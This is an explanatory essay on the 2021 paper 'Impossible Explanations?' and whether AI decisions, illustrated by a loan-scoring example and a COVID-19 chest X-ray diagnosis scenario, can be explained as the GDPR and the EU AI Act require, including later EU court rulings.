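# "Impossible Explanations?" (Hamon et al., 2021) on whether AI decisions can be explained as the GDPR requires

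## The paper and the law it tests

In *Impossible Explanations?*, Hamon, Junklewitz and colleagues (2021) asked whether anyone can explain the decisions of a complex AI system well enough to satisfy the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. They concluded that for some systems the available explanations may be too poor to protect the people affected, and that organisations will also need other safeguards, such as a formal risk assessment before they use the system.

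"Impossible Explanations?" is an eleven-page paper in the proceedings of FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, which was scheduled as an online event for 3 to 10 March 2021 (ACM FAccT, 2021). Three of its six authors, Ronan Hamon, Henrik Junklewitz and Ignacio Sanchez, were on the technical side and had contributed to a workshop report from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service (Devos, Dottori et al.). Gianclaudio Malgieri and Paul de Hert are data protection scholars from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where de Hert co-founded the Brussels Privacy Hub in 2014. The sixth author, Laurent Beslay, had already written a 2018 article on data portability with Sanchez and both legal scholars, according to Malgieri's publication list on researchportal.be.

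The legal half of the paper sets out what the GDPR requires. The technical half considers hospital software that diagnoses COVID-19 from a chest X-ray with no doctor involved, and examines what current methods could tell the patient. Because this is a worked scenario and not an experiment on patients, the conclusion depends on both halves. Even a crude explanation would be enough if the law required very little.

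### What a person must be told

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. It distinguishes the data subject, the person whose data an organisation uses, from the data controller, the body that decides why and how to use that data. In the scenario, the patient is the data subject and the hospital is the data controller.

Three provisions with almost identical wording require the controller to inform people about automated decisions. They differ mainly in timing. Article 13(2)(f) requires the information when the controller collects data directly from the person. Article 14(2)(g) covers data obtained elsewhere, such as from a credit bureau. Article 15(1)(h) lets people request the information at any time, including after a decision has gone against them. Under all three, the controller must disclose that it uses automated decision-making and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved",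 along with the significance and expected consequences for the person. The duty applies "at least" to the decisions that Article 22 restricts. How far it extends beyond those decisions is unclear, and PHG Foundation's *Regulating Transparency* (2020), a study of machine learning in healthcare, devotes a section to the phrase "at least".

The regulation defines neither "meaningful" nor "logic". In their guidance, the EU's data protection authorities, then organised as the Article 29 Working Party, accepted that machine learning can be hard to understand, but told companies to find "simple ways to tell the individual about the rationale behind" a decision, or about the criteria used. Companies did not always have to attempt a complex account of the algorithm or disclose all of it. A post on the blog of the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2018) pointed out that a controller can pass on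 the criteria only if it knows them. The controller must therefore understand its system at least well enough to identify them.

### Decisions without a human

Article 22 goes beyond information by giving people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Both conditions must hold, and PHG Foundation's *A right to explanation* (2024) cautions that much medical machine learning will not meet them. Software that marks a suspicious patch for a radiologist, who then decides for herself, normally falls outside the article, which is why the scenario does not include a doctor.

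The phrase "right not to be subject" could mean either that such decisions are unlawful from the start or only that people may object to them. In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, Mike (2026) reads the article as a qualified prohibition, meaning a ban that does not apply when the controller meets certain conditions. He bases this reading on a later ruling by the EU's highest court.

On either reading, Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions in three situations:

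- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Where the controller relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to protect the person's rights. At a minimum, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision, but the article does not include an explanation among these minimum safeguards.

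Article 22(4) also restricts the use of health data. A solely automated decision may use them only if the patient has explicitly consented or if a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards. The provision of care, the ground on which hospitals usually process medical records, is not enough. A hospital that wanted software to diagnose patients by itself would therefore have narrower legal grounds than a bank that wanted software to refuse loans.

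Recital 71 repeats the safeguards of Article 22(3) and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and set out its reasons. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals alone do not bind anyone. Recital 71's examples of automated decisions are the refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment, both of which typically begin with a form the applicant fills in.

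### The dispute over a right to explanation

After the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, many commentators claimed that it had created a "right to explanation". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi rejected this in 2017 in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general, such as its criteria and decision rules, from an explanation of why it reached a specific decision about a specific person. They argued that Articles 13 to 15 guarantee only the general kind, which amounts to a right to be informed. A right to an explanation of a specific decision would have to come from Article 22(3), but the legislators had left it out. The omission looks deliberate, since the European Parliament had proposed putting an explanation in the binding text and the final compromise kept it only in the recital.

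Other lawyers thought this too narrow. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is only "meaningful" if it helps the person use her other rights, and that an account of a system's logic that does so will usually explain the individual decision too. Malgieri, who later co-wrote "Impossible Explanations?" with five others, joined Giovanni Comandé in defending a right to "legibility", by which people should be able to understand, without expert help, what an algorithm does with their data. The point about the missing words in Article 22(3) is still hard to dispute on the text.

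The narrow reading is weaker on Article 15, because a person can request access after the decision, when the reasons for it already exist. *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (2021) goes further and reads the regulation as providing for explanations both before the decision, under Articles 13 to 15, and after it, under Article 22(3).

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that the right would be worth much even if it existed. Selbst and Solon Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, started from a different problem, that machine-learning models can defy human intuition. According to Open Rights Group's *Machine learning and the right to explanation in GDPR*, they proposed that accountability should focus more on the process around a model, through impact assessments and records of design choices, than on the model itself. Hamon and colleagues reached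 a similar view.

They could reach it without settling whether the right exists, because the listed safeguards already depend on some understanding. A patient who does not know why the software reached its diagnosis has little basis for contesting it, and a doctor who reviews the case needs to be able to assess what the software did. The authorities' guidance also links the safeguards to understanding. The required level of detail could then vary with the stakes. One proposal from before 2021 would give people a general account of the system when the risk is low, an account for their group when it is moderate, and an individual explanation when it is high. A diagnosis is high-risk, so it would call for an individual explanation, which is the most technically demanding kind.

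### What explanation methods can tell a person

The field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for showing what an AI system does or why it gave a particular output. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* points out that legal debates tend to overlook how difficult this is. A loan is a good first example, and the 2022 follow-up, *Bridging the gap between AI and explainability in the GDPR*, also uses credit scoring, alongside the X-ray case.

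A hypothetical bank scores loan applications with a formula. Everyone starts with 20 points, gains 1 for each €1,000 of yearly income and 4 for each year in the current job, and loses 15 for each missed payment. The bank lends at 60 points or more. Anna earns €30,000, has been in her job for two years and has missed one payment. Her score is 20 + 30 + 8 − 15 = 43, so the bank refuses her application.

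This formula is an interpretable model, meaning that people can follow its working directly. Short decision trees and simple regressions are also interpretable. The formula is a global explanation because it explains the whole model, while Anna's sum is a local explanation because it explains a single decision.

Suppose the bank now replaces the formula with a neural network, a model whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers adjusted during training. Anna would learn nothing from a printout of those numbers. The bank needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for a model that people cannot read. To keep the arithmetic easy to check, assume the network scores everyone exactly as the formula did.

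Feature attribution methods estimate how much each input, or feature, contributed to the output. LIME, a widely used method, creates many slightly altered copies of Anna's file, runs them through the network and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies most like her file. Anna would learn that, for someone like her, a missed payment lowers the score by 15 points and an extra €1,000 of income raises it by 1. With a real network, these figures would hold only for files similar to hers and would change with how similarity is defined.

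SHAP compares Anna with a baseline, here the average applicant, who scores 74. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. This rule comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a joint result among the players.

| Input | Anna | Average applicant | Points per unit | Effect on Anna's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, in €1,000 | 30 | 40 | +1 | −10 |
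| Years in current job | 2 | 5 | +4 | −12 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.4 | −15 | −9 |

The effects add up to −31, the full drop from 74 to 43. By this measure, Anna's short time in her job counted against her most, while the missed payment stands out in the LIME figures. Both explanations are correct because they measure different things, but an applicant who saw only one would understand the bank's reasons for rejecting her differently depending on which one it was.

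A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the outcome to change. For example, Anna would have got the loan with an income of €47,000, or with €32,000 and no missed payment. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) recommended such statements because they can help a person to act even without an explanation of how the model works. The bank still has to choose which of the many true counterfactuals to give Anna.

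All of this works because Anna recognises the inputs. She knows what she earns and can dispute a missed payment recorded in error. An image, however, reaches the model as a grid of pixels, and a single pixel has no meaning by itself, as Lahiri, Alipour and colleagues note. The number of input combinations that SHAP has to account for also grows exponentially. Three inputs have 8 possible combinations, but a modest image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs, and the number of combinations has more than 15,000 digits. Any practical method therefore has to group pixels and approximate.

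For images, developers therefore often use a saliency map, a picture that marks the areas with the most influence on the output. One way to make it is to cover parts of the image in turn and record how much the output changes. The map shows which areas mattered but not which of their features did, so a bright patch could reflect a shape, a texture or a flaw in the scan. A counterfactual for an image is another image with some pixels changed, and understanding what the change means takes training. The GDPR requires controllers to give information in an intelligible form, in clear and plain language, but a patient without that training may not be able to interpret either picture.

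## The authors' case: an X-ray diagnosis the patient cannot check

Hamon and colleagues built their argument around a patient with this problem. She comes to a hospital's emergency ward with COVID-19 symptoms during a severe local outbreak, and a nurse tells her that her blood tests suggest a possible infection. Normally a doctor would now decide whether to admit her to the intermediate care ward, because pneumonia from COVID-19 can worsen quickly, but no doctor will be free for at least several hours. She can choose to rely instead on the hospital's software, which has exceptional authorisation to decide from a chest X-ray whether a patient probably has the disease.

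Hospitals were adopting AI during the pandemic to cope with the load, including for triage, the ranking of patients by urgency. But the authors assume that no doctor is involved, and this assumption brings the case under the strictest rules.

### Why Article 22 applies

The scenario is set up to meet the first condition of Article 22, the absence of meaningful human involvement. For the second, a legal or similarly significant effect, the authors point to the psychological effect of the diagnosis and to its medical consequences, such as access to further care or a period of quarantine. UK Human Rights Blog's *The GDPR v Machine Learning Algorithms* (2019) supports them on access to care, reporting that the official guidance gives decisions about access to health services as an example of a similarly significant effect. The medical consequences are also a stronger ground than the psychological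 effect, since a patient whom the software wrongly clears could go without a bed she needs.

The authors leave open which exception would make the decision lawful. It could be the patient's explicit consent or an EU or national law, and the scenario has elements of both. The GDPR requires consent to be free, which is doubtful for a sick person whose only alternative is to wait for hours without a diagnosis. A law would be a safer basis, but it would have to provide suitable safeguards itself, because Article 22(3) formally covers only decisions based on a contract or consent. The authors apply the Article 22(3) safeguards in either case, which goes slightly beyond the GDPR's text.

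The authors think the patient should get a general explanation before the software processes her X-ray, and again later if she asks. Because the risk is high, the hospital might also owe her an explanation of her own result.

### The software and its errors

*Bridging the gap between AI and explainability in the GDPR*, the 2022 follow-up by five of the six authors, describes a working system for this scenario. The system uses ResNet-50, a neural network with 50 layers and roughly 25 million adjustable numbers, trained with a published method for detecting COVID-19. Given an X-ray, the network returns a probability that the patient has the disease. On images outside its training data, it had an overall accuracy of 99% and detected 85% of infected patients (its sensitivity). Similar models had comparable published results.

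The 99% accuracy is less reassuring than it looks, because few of the test images can have shown infection. The system misses 15% of infected cases, yet all its errors make up only 1% of the test images, so infected cases can be at most 0.01 ÷ 0.15, or about 7%, of those images (this calculation is not the authors' own). If the true accuracy was 98.5% and the authors rounded it up, the limit is 10%. At 7%, a program that always answered "not infected" would be right 93% of the time.

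An emergency ward during an outbreak has a very different mix of patients. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients there have the disease and that the error rates from the test still hold. The test figures imply that the system wrongly flags at most about 1% of people without the disease.

| | Answer: "infected" | Answer: "not infected" |
|---|---|---|
| 300 infected patients | 255 | 45 |
| 700 uninfected patients | up to 7 | at least 693 |

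Overall accuracy drops to about 95%. A positive answer is still very reliable, but about 6% of patients with a negative answer have COVID-19, and they may leave without treatment and infect others. So patients who get a negative answer have the greatest need to be able to question it.

The hospital also has to choose the probability above which it treats the output as a diagnosis. A lower cut-off would catch some of the 45 but cause more false alarms. The cut-off decides the outcome for a borderline patient, and the hospital could explain this part of the logic to anyone in two sentences.

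### What each layer of explanation offers

Hamon et al. (2021) tried out several explanations for this system, from general information beforehand to a counterfactual about the individual decision afterwards. Their approach draws on "multi-layered explanations". In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2019) called on controllers to produce such explanations through the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 35 requires this study of risks to people's rights before high-risk processing. In the X-ray case, the layers have to inform the patient, give her a way to contest the result and enable a doctor to intervene.

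General information does the first job fairly well. Before the X-ray, the hospital can tell the patient that software will make the diagnosis, that developers trained it on earlier images with known results, how often it is wrong, and what happens after each possible result. She can use this to decide whether to consent. A doctor who knows about the 85% sensitivity will be wary of negative results. But every patient gets the same information, so it gives no patient grounds to dispute her own diagnosis.

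An explanation for a group of patients is more specific. In an invented example, the hospital knows that the software misses more cases in the first days of illness. A patient who fell ill yesterday could then ask for a second look, and the doctor would have a reason to agree. But the explanation still describes only an average, and the hospital can give it only for groups whose results it has measured.

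The counterfactual is the only layer that concerns the patient's own X-ray. It is a version of the image altered enough to reverse the diagnosis. Anna, the loan applicant in the earlier example, could respond to a counterfactual by paying her bills on time or waiting until she earned more. The patient cannot change her lungs, so she can use the altered image only to check the diagnosis. To do that, she would need to know what the altered area shows and whether it is a sign of the disease.

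Saliency maps, which mark the areas of an image that most influenced the result, do little more to help her check the diagnosis. Researchers at HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, do not expect these maps to help people appeal decisions, because they do not show how the model works. They would rather have developers disclose the reasoning behind a system's design and document the data that went into it.

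A doctor can learn more from these pictures than the patient can. If the marked area lies on a printed label at the edge of the X-ray and not in the lung, the doctor can discard the result. The official guidance requires a reviewer to have the authority and ability to change the decision. The follow-up adds that human supervision can be effective only if the reviewer can assess what the software did.

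This may not always be true. A doctor who arrives a few hours later can read the X-ray himself or order a laboratory test, and then replace the software's diagnosis with his own, even if he doesn't understand how the software reached its diagnosis. The authors' point is stronger for the most advanced tools, which they say can detect weak patterns that humans cannot see. If the software relied on such a pattern, a doctor who looks at the same image and finds nothing will not know whether the software is wrong or he has missed the disease.

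### Why the explanations fall short

Some of the difficulty comes from the data. The authors observe that the GDPR's rules best suit tables, where each column has a defined meaning. Credit scoring, the second case in the follow-up, uses such data, and an explanation can give an expert an overview in advance or justify a refusal to an applicant who contests it. The authors think the simple models in that case may still have some of the same limitations. They go further on the X-ray case, writing that generally legible explanations "may be simply impossible".

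The models have also become more complex. In a simple regression, the weight on each input shows how much that input counts. ResNet-50 has no such weights for a doctor to look up, and methods such as SHAP can only approximate each input's effect in a model of this size. The authors see a trade-off between performance and explainability. If they are right, a hospital that switched to a model people can read would misdiagnose more patients.

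Their third cause is that machine learning finds correlations. A satisfactory explanation, they argue, often depends on a causal link between the input and the decision, which current methods cannot clearly establish. A counterfactual does show one kind of causal link, that changing certain pixels changes the answer, but it doesn't show whether the pattern has anything to do with the disease. Suppose that most of the infected patients in the training data came from one hospital whose X-ray machine prints a letter in the corner of each image. The network could learn to rely on the letter. It would then be true that the software answered "infected" because of the letter, but this explanation would give the patient no reason to believe that she is ill.

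Finally, the explanations themselves need explaining. To understand a SHAP value, for example, a person has to know which average the method compared against. Most methods give everyone the same output, regardless of what they already know, and cannot respond to questions. The authors also cite the "transparency fallacy", the worry that a person may lack the technical background, the attention or, for the moment, the mental capacity to understand even a meaningful explanation. A patient with a high fever who is struggling to breathe could lack all three.

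A hospital could ease this last problem considerably by testing its wording on patients or having a nurse go through the result with them. The correlation problem is more serious, because better presentation cannot supply a medical reason that the software never used.

### The dilemma and the third way

If the law strictly requires explanations and the available ones are inadequate, regulators face what the follow-up calls an impossible choice. They can prohibit the more advanced systems because nobody can explain them, or tolerate systems that breach the GDPR's transparency duties. A ban would leave the patient waiting for a doctor even if the software was good enough to help her, and tolerating breaches would mean that nobody enforces her rights.

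The authors propose a third option, in which explanation is one safeguard among several. They argue that Article 22(3) and recital 71 provide for a range of tools, such as human intervention, contestation and audits of the algorithm, and that Articles 13 to 15 do not expressly require a full explanation. This reading also weakens the dilemma. The hospital faces an impossible choice only if the GDPR is read strictly, as requiring a full explanation. Otherwise, a hospital that gives less is not necessarily breaking the law.

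When the best available explanation is not good enough, the authors want the controller to add a DPIA and publish at least parts of it. The hospital would have to carry out the assessment anyway, since it uses new technology to process the health data of vulnerable people, but the GDPR does not require publication. The document would describe the system's logic, assess whether its use is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to patients and the measures against them. The hospital should also seek the views of patients or their representatives.

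For the X-ray system, the authors list three main risks. The software could work less well for some social groups and so restrict their access to treatment. False negatives could harm the patients themselves and the people they go on to infect. False positives could lead to unnecessary treatment, use up scarce drugs and cause distress. A hospital can work on all three without understanding the inside of the network:

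- it can check the training data for bias against minorities;
- it can regularly compare diagnoses with what later turned out to be true, and see whether the errors fall on particular groups;
- it can survey patients about harm, or run simulations to look for unequal treatment;
- it can send cases to a human when an audit has shown that the software tends to fail in them.

Some of these checks need more sensitive data about patients, such as their ethnicity, and the authors acknowledge that critics may object to this. The bank in the credit-scoring case could run similar checks, for instance on whether its system offers ruinous interest rates to people with a gambling addiction.

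Sending difficult cases to a human would change the hospital's system a good deal. On the figures above, the obvious cases to review are the negative ones, because they include all 45 missed infections. But about 740 of the 1,000 patients get a negative answer. If a doctor had to confirm each of them, roughly three quarters of the diagnoses would no longer be solely automated, and the hospital, which uses the software because it lacks doctors, would need them again.

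Alongside the DPIA, the authors propose a justification of the system under the principles in Article 5 of the GDPR, which include fairness, lawfulness, accuracy, data minimisation and accountability. The hospital would explain why it is entitled to use the software, and could cite considerations other than legibility. High performance where it could save lives "might warrant the risk" of results that people cannot follow. Thorough tests of performance and robustness might even count as information about the system's logic, at least for an expert or an auditor. The authors also warn that full technical transparency can help attackers, who may also manipulate the explanations.

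Whether the X-ray system would pass is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on what the hospital could realistically offer instead. A sensitivity of 85% looks poor compared with a good laboratory test, but better compared with several hours without a diagnosis. The answer also depends on what the hospital does with negative results. Isolating those patients until a doctor arrives is much easier to defend than sending them home.

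### What an audit can do for one patient

A patient with one of the 45 false negatives can read in the published assessment that the software misses 15% of infected people. So can the other 700 or so patients with a negative result, nearly all of whom were diagnosed correctly. She cannot learn from the assessment why the software cleared her, or find any reason in it to think that her own result is wrong. An audit protects patients as a population, but Article 22(3) gives each person the right to contest a decision.

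The authors answer that the new tools complement explanations and do not replace them. The patient would still get the best explanation available, however limited, and could still ask for a human to review her case. The audit would make her less likely to need that review.

Gillis and Simons defend the move away from individual explanations more directly, calling the debate about a right to explanation misguided. They think the central question is who has to justify what to whom, and that this calls for accountability at the level of the whole system more than for technical explanations to isolated individuals. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) describes a similar disagreement in medicine. Some hold that doctors and patients need an explanation of each decision to trust it and to get the diagnosis right, while others hold that a record of high accuracy is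 reason enough to believe a result.

A good record gives the patient a reason to believe her diagnosis, just as people trust a pregnancy test without knowing its chemistry, but it does not help her challenge the diagnosis. In this scenario, she can challenge it because a doctor eventually arrives and can order a laboratory test. The test can settle whether she has the disease, so she does not have to show that the software went wrong. The third way therefore works better for the X-ray than the objection suggests, provided that the hospital offers the test quickly and without first asking her for reasons.

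Credit scoring lacks this remedy. An applicant whom the bank turns down never gets to show that she would have repaid the loan, so she depends more on the bank's reasons, which are fortunately also easier to give. The hard case for the authors' proposal would be a decision with inputs as opaque as an X-ray and no independent test of the result, such as the rejection of a job applicant by software based on a video interview.

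### How strong the claim is

The authors found that the complexity of current machine learning is hard to reconcile with the legal requirements, especially where people without expertise have to understand the explanation. They conclude that in some cases the quality of explanations "might not" be adequate under the GDPR. This is more cautious than the phrase "impossible explanations" suggests, and the title puts a question mark after that phrase.

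To prove impossibility, the authors would have to define an adequate explanation and show that no method could provide one. They do neither. They leave the legal standard open, and the 2022 system is a single network for a single disease. They also note that research on explanation methods is moving fast and may overcome some of the limits they describe, such as explanations that cannot adapt to the recipient. Their case against legibility rests on how the methods work. They did not test what patients understood from the explanations, and such a test could strengthen or weaken their case.

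## How much explanation the GDPR requires

Hamon and colleagues left the legal standard open in 2021, before the EU's highest court had ruled on it, but their conclusion depends on that standard. The X-ray system fails if the patient must be able to follow the network's reasoning, but it might pass if she needs only enough information to do something about the result.

### Two readings of the duty

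The demanding reading starts from the right to contest a decision. Contesting a decision requires giving grounds, and a person who does not know the reasons for the decision can only guess what grounds to give. The reviewer has the same difficulty. A doctor who cannot tell what the software relied on will either confirm its answer because it is usually right or start the assessment over, and neither is a review of the decision. On this view, Article 22(3) does not need to list explanation as a safeguard, because the safeguards it lists are useless without it.

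On the modest reading, how much explanation is required depends on what the person needs it for. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell named three aims: to understand the decision, to find grounds to contest it, and to learn what to change next time. They argued that none of these depends on knowing the model's internal logic. A bank can find a counterfactual by running its model on altered inputs, without disclosing the model. Wachter and her colleagues did not think the GDPR required even counterfactuals, but they recommended giving them voluntarily, for favourable decisions as well as refusals.

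A counterfactual shows what a model responds to, even if the response makes no sense. "Impossible Explanations?" gives the example of a person who trusts someone only because he is a Capricorn. Revealing a senseless response helps people contest decisions. For example, a patient has an excellent reason to challenge her diagnosis if she learns that it changes when the letter printed in the corner of her X-ray is removed.

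That works because anyone can recognise a letter. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's ideal counterfactual changes the input as little as possible, and for an image network the smallest effective change is often a slight shift in many pixels that people can't see. Developers can make the method produce visible changes instead, but a patient shown a slightly cloudier lung needs a radiologist to explain what it means. The modest reading is therefore persuasive for loans but much less so for X-rays.

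### Contesting a diagnosis without an explanation

Perhaps the patient does not need an explanation, since a doctor can reread the X-ray or order a test and make his own diagnosis, just as an appeal court that rehears a case can decide it without the first judge's reasons. This seems right for a patient who gets a test quickly.

This leaves open who gets the test. On the earlier figures, the hospital would have to retest about 16 patients the software had cleared to find one missed infection. If it cannot test them all, it has to choose among the patients who ask, and it will want to hear their reasons. To give reasons, those patients would again need an explanation. A patient whom the software wrongly clears must also suspect a mistake before she asks for anything.

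A retest also does not fix the software. If the network missed more infections in women than in men, each woman who got a test would benefit, but the software would continue to clear the others. A test also cannot show whether the hospital acted lawfully, which a patient may want to know if she goes home and infects her family.

### When a score counts as a decision

"Impossible Explanations?" kept doctors out of its scenario so that Article 22 would apply. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) has since made that precaution less necessary in *OQ v Land Hessen*, which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified only as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business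 partners made the actual decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Under a narrower reading, the agency would not have had to explain the logic to applicants because it had not formally decided anything, and the bank could not have explained it because it generally did not have the information.

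The X-ray network also returns a probability. If an outside company ran it for a hospital whose doctors almost always followed the result, the output would probably count as a decision, even if a doctor signed it. This is less certain where the hospital runs the software itself, because the Court was closing a gap between separate organisations. Even so, the ruling strengthens the argument of "Impossible Explanations?", since the problem it describes now reaches well beyond the rare hospital with no doctor available.

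The ruling mostly makes things harder for the hospital. The Court of Justice read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if no patient invokes it. It also held that a national law authorising automated decisions must at least provide for human intervention and let the person express their point of view and challenge the decision. "Impossible Explanations?" had already assumed that its patient would have these safeguards.

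Drawing on recital 71, the Court added that such a law must require appropriate statistical procedures, measures to minimise errors, and protection against discrimination. These safeguards are close to the audits that "Impossible Explanations?" proposed. But a hospital that relied on such a law would have to provide them anyway, so it could hardly use them to justify a weaker explanation.

### What the explanation must contain

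In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and showed her a score that indicated very good credit. In October 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient, but the agency provided nothing more.

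A Vienna court then had to enforce that ruling and appointed an expert. He wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data count the same. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check all this.

The Vienna court asked whether information is meaningful only if it lets a person contest the decision "in a real, profound and promising way". The Court of Justice did not adopt those words, but it accepted much of this demanding reading. It reasoned that the information serves mainly to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons for it. Article 15(1)(h) therefore gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of its result.

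The ruling contradicts Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, who denied in 2017 that such a right existed. They were right that Article 22(3) does not mention one, but the Court found it in Article 15, which it interpreted using recital 71. The ruling also means that a hospital that offers a free retest still owes an explanation to any patient who asks for one, even though the retest goes a long way towards honouring the right to contest.

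The Court also compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch word means useful and the Romanian one relevant, while the German and English words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation has to be both understandable and useful.

The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The bank in the earlier example could probably still send Anna its scoring rule, which fits in two sentences. A printout of the X-ray network's numbers would not meet the legal requirement and would be useless in practice. The judgment supports the position in "Impossible Explanations?" that people without expertise must be able to understand the explanation.

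The judgment is less favourable to "Impossible Explanations?" on complexity. The Court held that complex operations do not relieve the controller of its duty to explain. A hospital therefore cannot answer a patient by saying that neural networks are inexplicable and referring her to its published risk assessment. "Impossible Explanations?" does not propose replacing explanations altogether with the assessment, but it does assume that good safeguards can make up for a poor explanation. The judgment does not support that assumption.

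The required content may be fairly modest, though. The hospital must describe the procedure and principles clearly enough for the patient to understand which of her data the software used. In the scenario, her blood tests suggest an infection, but the software uses only the X-ray. If it clears her, knowing this gives her a good reason to ask for a doctor, and the hospital can tell her without knowing how the network works internally. General information can therefore give a patient grounds to question her own result when she combines it with something she knows about herself. A patient without such evidence would still have few grounds for doing so.

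The Court of Justice added that, for profiling like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had recommended eight years earlier, and a lender can provide it easily, as Anna's case showed. An altered X-ray arguably fits the Court's description too, and a diagnosis seems to fall within the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes the analysis of a person's health. But the patient must also be able to understand the altered image, and CK's case did not involve data that the person cannot read, so the judgment leaves the paper's hardest example undecided.

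The explanation must cover the procedure "actually applied". If the agency's real assessment of CK differed from the one it showed her, the agency has to explain the difference. Likewise, a hospital could tell a patient that the software had looked for signs of pneumonia only if it knew this was true, and whether it can know that depends on how accurate explanation methods are.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where it would reveal a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not permit this blanket rule. A controller that wants to withhold information from someone must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in each case. The supplier of the X-ray software therefore could not block a patient's request by marking everything confidential.

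This procedure helps the X-ray patient less than it helps CK. A credit agency that withholds its weights knows the reasons for its decision, but the supplier of a neural network may have no intelligible explanation to disclose. "Impossible Explanations?" favors expert scrutiny, and the procedure still suits that approach, since an authority can make sense of test records that would mean little to a patient.

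The GDPR normally gives a controller a month to answer an access request, and a dispute can take much longer. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the EU Court of Justice's judgment. An emergency patient needs to act within hours, so an explanation will mostly be useful to her afterwards, in a complaint or a claim for compensation.

### A second right in the AI Act

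The EU's 2024 AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Article 86 entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision and of the decision's main elements. They can demand these from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which here is the hospital. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it can apply even when a doctor takes part.

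Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, including the triage of emergency patients. X-ray software seems more like a medical device. Medical devices come under Annex I, a list of product safety laws. Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk only under that annex, so patients would have no right under Article 86 when a radiology department uses an ordinary diagnostic tool.

The scenario is different, because the diagnosis affects who gets a bed in intermediate care while no doctor is free, which is effectively triage. A system can also fall under both annexes, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, specifies which assessment procedure providers must follow in that case. So Article 86 probably covers the X-ray patient. The supplier could dispute this if it had sold the software for diagnosis alone, since classification under the Act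 depends on a system's intended purpose.

Article 86 would add little to the rights the patient already has after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It applies only where EU law does not otherwise provide the same right, and its wording concerns the decision more than the network. The hospital could tell her that the software made the diagnosis alone, what probability it returned, what the cut-off was, and that a negative result meant she would not get a bed. Article 86 matters more for patients whose doctor actually makes the decision with the software's help, because Article 22 GDPR does not protect them.

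It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date and postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is not in that chapter, so the right appears to have applied since August. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

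A hospital could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then. The patient could answer that the legislators listed exactly which provisions they wanted to postpone and did not include Article 86. Her argument is simpler, but it might not succeed before that date. Even afterwards, software already on the market has a grace period as long as its design does not change.

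### Where the omnibus changes stand

The postponement was part of the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament approved the AI part in a final vote in June 2026, with 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* (2026). That part entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

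The effect on the authors' proposal is mixed. Hospitals and suppliers now have longer to prepare for the high-risk rules, which cover bias, accuracy and robustness, much as the proposed audits would. However, a new Article 4a lets organisations that use AI systems process sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The hospital could use this provision to check whether its software misses more infections in some ethnic groups, though the authors had expected such a check to draw criticism.

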